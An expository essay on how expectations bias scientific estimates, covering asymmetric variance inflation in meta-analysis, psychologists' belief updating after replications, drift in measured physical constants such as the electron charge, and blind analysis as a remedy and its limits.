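Suppose six trials of a drug measure reductions in blood pressure of 3, 5, 6, 9, 12 and 13 mm Hg, each with a quoted standard error of 2. The average is 8. The results have a variance of 16, but the quoted errors account for only 4, leaving 12 unexplained. Random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true effect varies from study to study, so it adds the same extra variance to every study. Here it adds 12, which gives each trial a variance of 16, or a standard error of 4.

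An advocate of the drug might instead add the 12 only to trials below the advocate's current estimate, and a sceptic might add it only to trials above the sceptic's own. Both would be following the constant variance ratio model with k = 4.

| Reviewer | Standard error given to each trial | Pooled estimate | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the quoted errors | 2 | 8 | 0.8 |
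| Adds variance to every trial | 4 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Advocate | 4 if below the estimate, otherwise 2 | 10.3 | 1.2 |
| Sceptic | 4 if above the estimate, otherwise 2 | 6 | 1.0 |

The advocate gives the trials at 12 and 13 full weight and the other four a quarter each, so the estimate is (25 + 23/4)/3, or 10.25. The advocate's 95% range runs from about 8 to 12.5, and the sceptic's from about 4 to 8. Both reviewers read the same six trials, but someone comparing their reviews would think the evidence conflicts.

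More trials would not make the advocate and the sceptic agree. If the true average effect is 8 and results scatter around it with a standard deviation of 4, the lasting bias is 0.55 × 4, or 2.2, so the advocate settles at 10.2 and the sceptic at 5.8. The reviewer who adds variance to every trial settles at the true average of 8.

Doubting every study needlessly can make a pooled estimate less precise. Suppose one trial has a standard error of 1, five have a standard error of 3, and these errors are correct. Weighting the trials by their quoted errors gives a pooled estimate with a standard error of 0.8. A reviewer who adds an unnecessary variance of 12 to each trial cuts the best trial's share of the weight from 64% to 24%, and the real standard error rises to 1.04. The estimate is still right on average, because no trial's weight depends on its result. It would be biased if small trials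 with disappointing results tended to stay unpublished, and the extra variance would add to that bias by giving small trials more weight.

### How psychologists respond to replications

A replication repeats an earlier study to see whether its result holds. Many results in psychology have not held, so researchers have often had reason to revise their estimates. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) tested whether they do. It followed 1,096 psychologists before and after four large replication projects.

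Each psychologist read summaries of up to three original findings. For each finding, they estimated the size of the effect and the probability that it was nontrivial, defined as a difference between groups of more than 0.1 standard deviations. At least a year later, they read the replication results and answered again. Some, chosen at random, had also predicted at the start how various results would change their minds.

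McDiarmid turned each person's two answers into a bell curve and combined it with the replication result by Bayes' rule. For example, someone who estimates an effect of 0.25 and is 85% sure that it exceeds 0.1 has a prior with a standard deviation of 0.145. If the replication finds 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05, the posterior is centred on 0.07, and the probability of an effect above 0.1 falls to 27%.

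The table shows the average probability that psychologists gave to a non-trivial effect.

| | Before | Predicted | After | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication should lower confidence | 63% | 31% | 28% | 5% |
| Replication should raise confidence | 68% | 70% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists changed their beliefs at least as much as they had predicted, and more than predicted when the evidence was favourable. (The journal article describes them as changing as much as predicted.) But they changed them much less than the model did in both directions, which is the pattern of conservatism. They made about 60% of the model's change when a replication should have lowered their confidence, and about 40% when it should have raised it. Confirmation bias would have made the shortfall larger for the failed replications, because on average the psychologists began by thinking the effects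 were probably real.

McDiarmid also looked for biased criticism. The psychologists who made predictions rated the quality of each replication before its result was public, and again after reading the result. Those who had believed more strongly in an effect did not become clearly harsher after a replication that counted against it. One analysis found a weak tendency of this kind, which was no longer significant after adjusting for the earlier ratings, but a small effect remains possible. Among people who started out equally confident in a finding, each additional point on a five-point scale of how much they wanted it to survive was associated with ending about two percentage points more confident in it.

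The shortfall may not be a mistake. The model assumes that the replication's quoted error is accurate and that both studies measured the same effect. In the example above, someone who allows for an extra standard deviation of 0.05, because the two studies may have differed in ways nobody noticed, should end at 43% instead of 27%. With an extra 0.1, they should end at 61%. Random-effects meta-analysis makes the same even-handed allowance. McDiarmid checked the cases in which psychologists gave the replication the highest marks for quality and for similarity to the original. The psychologists still ended at 17% when the model's answer was 4%, and at 83% when it was 98%. However, they gave these marks on three-point scales, which are too coarse to register a small doubt.

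The study measured psychologists' responses to one replication per finding, so it could not show whether their estimates would eventually reach the truth. They would under mild conservatism but not under directional discounting. The psychologists also read short summaries that gave the sample size and the effect, which left them little to misread. Many probably guessed what the study was about and may have changed their answers more than usual to avoid looking stubborn. The study also could not detect bias in how they analyse their own data. The results do fit those for the researchers in Vivalt and Coville's sample, who leaned only slightly toward good news.

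### Too much movement as well as too little

Later work suggests that scientists sometimes change their beliefs too much. *How do Researchers Update Their Beliefs?*, a Metascience conference abstract, describes a survey of 214 scientists who were helping to run six large replication projects. They gave their estimates before collecting data, after seeing their own laboratory's result, and after seeing every laboratory's results. They changed their beliefs more than the data justified. When the result was not statistically significant, their belief in the effect fell sharply, almost regardless of the size of the measured effect.

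Relying on significance in this way means treating very similar results as opposites. With a standard error of 0.05, an effect of 0.09 is not significant and an effect of 0.11 is, although they are almost equally good evidence. These scientists had also gathered some of the data themselves, unlike most of McDiarmid's psychologists, and they were judging the original hypothesis as well as the size of the effect. Either difference could explain why one group updated too much and the other too little.

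*How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* (2023) found that only about 2% of the researchers it tested combined several results by Bayes' rule, while many seemed to count how many were significant. The researchers' average belief in the theory was about 25% when no result was significant and 33% when one was. Suppose four replications each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If only one is significant, someone who started at 50% should fall to 13%, because a real effect would usually produce three or four significant results. People who count the one success in the theory's favour will end up too confident.

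These researchers all judged completed results, whereas the teams in *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* each chose their own method for analysing the same data on whether religious people report higher well-being. The share of teams that thought the hypothesis likely rose from 74% before the analysis to 95% after it. The data may have supported the hypothesis, or teams may have chosen methods that produced the answer they expected. Comparing beliefs before and after the analysis cannot separate these explanations.

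### Did measured constants creep towards the truth?

Physicists have worried about this problem for decades. The standard example, from Feynman's *Cargo Cult Science* (1974), is the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan measured it with falling drops of oil and got a value that was slightly too low because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, later values rose gradually until they settled at the correct one, because experimenters looked for a reason to reject numbers far above Millikan's and did not look so hard when their numbers were close to his.

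This behaviour would produce a slow rise. In units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, Millikan's value was 1.592 and the true one is 1.602. Suppose new experiments have a noise of 0.005, and that experimenters publish any result within 0.01 of the accepted value but repeat the work if it falls outside. The first experimenter rejects results above 1.602, which is about half of them, so the published value averages 1.598. If that becomes the accepted value, the next published value averages 1.601, and the one after that averages almost exactly 1.602. If everyone kept comparing their results with Millikan's, published values would keep averaging 1.598.

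The record only partly fits this story. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) collects the published values its author could find. The last column below shows how far each was from the modern value, as a multiple of that measurement's quoted error.

| Year | Experimenters | Value | Distance from modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | 1.5920 | −3.4 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | 1.5924 | −4.3 |
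| 1929 | Bäcklin | 1.5988 | −0.7 |
| 1931 | Bearden | 1.6031 | +0.9 |
| 1935 | Bearden | 1.6023 | +0.7 |
| 1936 | Kellström | 1.6071 | +1.3 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | 1.5850 | −6.4 |
| 1937 | von Friesen | 1.5998 | −1.4 |

The values from 1928, 1929 and 1931 rise in steps, as Feynman described, but the rise took three years. Later results fell on both sides of the modern value, and one was well below Millikan's. SciPython concludes that only two experiments using other methods seem tied to Millikan's value, and that the error margin of one of them includes the modern value. By about 1930, physicists were also openly discussing the conflict between Millikan's value and the new ones from X-rays. The list shows that Feynman's example is weaker than its fame suggests, but it doesn't prove him wrong, because it is incomplete and cannot include results that experimenters discarded.

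Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes a stronger case, in which Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a magnetic property. They expected 1 and found 1.02, with an error of 0.10, but the correct value is about 2. The American physicist Samuel Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4.

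Jeng also reports work by Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff on the history of measured constants. Values for the speed of light clustered around one figure for years, then jumped to another, often many error margins away. Henrion and Fischhoff found that experimenters had generally quoted errors that were too small. The exception was a ratio between two versions of the ohm. Experimenters knew this ratio should equal 1, and their results agreed with 1 so closely that the probability of such agreement by chance was only 1 in 200.

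*Blind Analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) disputes such evidence. It argues that, in the histories of four quantities, the large jumps in the measured value came with large improvements in accuracy, which suggests that physicists had switched to a new technique. If everyone uses the same flawed method, their results will cluster around the same wrong value even without confirmation bias. In Bailey's data, physics measurements published close together in time agree more than those published far apart, but Bailey says that either shared expectations or shared methods could be responsible.

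Results that agree too well are harder to explain by shared flaws, because even a flawed method should produce the scatter that its noise implies. Croft and Dailey (2011), in *On the measurement of cosmological parameters*, found that of 28 measurements of the density of dark energy published since 2003, only 2 were more than one standard error from the result of the WMAP satellite, when about 9 should have been. If the measurements were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 450 times. But cosmologists often reuse the same data, which also makes their results agree. Before 2000, cosmologists often had the opposite problem, and their quoted errors were about half as large as they should have been. For about twenty years, one group of astronomers put the Hubble constant, which measures how fast the universe is expanding, near 50, and another put it near 100. Measurements now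 put it at about 70, so both groups were wrong by more than their quoted errors allowed.

Together, these cases make it likely that expectations have pulled some measured constants toward accepted values. They don't show how common or how large the effect is.

### Hiding the answer

Scientists can pull a result toward the value they expect without being dishonest. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* traces this bias to the habit of searching for errors in an analysis until the result agrees with expectations, then stopping. Each correction may be a real improvement, but experimenters whose first result happened to agree never look for the errors that would have moved it away from the expected value.

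In a blind analysis, experimenters do all of this work without seeing the answer. Frank Dunnington used an early version in the 1930s to measure the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. As *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* recounts, the result depended on an angle in his apparatus, which he did not measure accurately until he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish. Today, analysts often have a computer add a secret number to the result. They can still see whether two runs agree, because the same number shifts both, but they can't see whether either agrees with the accepted value. They therefore need some other basis for deciding when to stop searching for errors.

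Jeng gives a case in which blind analysis changed the answer. The physicist William Fairbank and his group searched for free quarks, which should carry a third of an electron's charge. They measured charges of −0.343, 0.001 and 0.328 on small metal spheres, very close to −1/3, 0 and 1/3. When they repeated the analysis with a secret number added to the data, they got 0.189 and 0.253, which fit no major theory. According to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016), the group published nothing more on free quarks.

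Fixing weights in advance serves the same purpose for someone pooling studies. Suppose the reviewer of the six drug trials decides, before seeing any results, that three of them have weak designs and should get a quarter of the normal weight. If this doubt is unfounded, the standard error rises from 1.6 to 1.9, but the estimate has no lasting bias because the reviewer chose the weights without knowing the results. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* similarly recommends that when several groups in a large collaboration analyse the same data, they agree on how to combine their answers before they see them.

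Experimenters should publish their measurements without adjusting them towards their prior. A physicist in 1928 could reasonably have believed that the electron's charge was close to Millikan's value even after measuring a higher one. But if the physicist published a figure adjusted towards Millikan's, anyone who later averaged the two would count Millikan's evidence twice.

### What blinding cannot fix

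Blinding can make some errors harder to find. *Blind Analysis in Physics experiments* objects that it inhibits the search for faults in the apparatus and can hide unexpected events, and calls it overkill for a problem that may not exist. *A precision measurement of the muon decay parameter delta* (2011) had already answered the first objection by arguing that a measured value contains no information about whether it is correct. That claim is too strong, because a result wildly different from every earlier one is a good reason to check the equipment, as long as the experimenter would check just as hard after a result that agreed.

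*Measurement of the Free Neutron Lifetime in a Magneto-Gravitational Trap* (2024) shows how blinding works in practice. The analysts worked with holding times that a secret factor had altered by up to 0.17%, and they removed the factor only after at least two of them agreed on each set of data. They then discovered that an early error had led them to exclude seven good runs. Restoring these runs changed the lifetime for that part of the data by 1.0 second, as much as its statistical uncertainty. This meant changing the analysis after seeing the answer, but the experimenters reported what they had done so that readers could judge it. The secret factor could also shift a lifetime of about 15 minutes by only about 1.5 seconds, so the analysts could still have noticed a result that was ten seconds from the one they expected.

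Blinding would not have corrected Millikan's value for the electron's charge either, because he used the wrong viscosity of air. NIST, the American standards institute, says that his figure came almost entirely from a measurement by one of his students, who had made a subtle error. Only a different kind of experiment could expose it. With the right viscosity, his data give a charge that agrees with other methods. The laboratories in Bailey's comparisons were blind to the expected answer and still disagreed far more than their quoted errors allowed. Bailey expects that large disagreements in physics would become more common if expectations no longer influenced the results.

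Blinding and fixed weights also apply only to the analysis, not to the choice of which experiments to run. A field may even benefit if some of its members keep testing an unpopular idea, which they can do without distorting the results. Selective publication is more damaging. If an experimenter analyses ten experiments blind and then publishes only the five that support a theory, each result is reported accurately, but their average is biased toward the theory. Feynman advised scientists to decide to publish a result before knowing how it will come out, which extends the same principle to publication.
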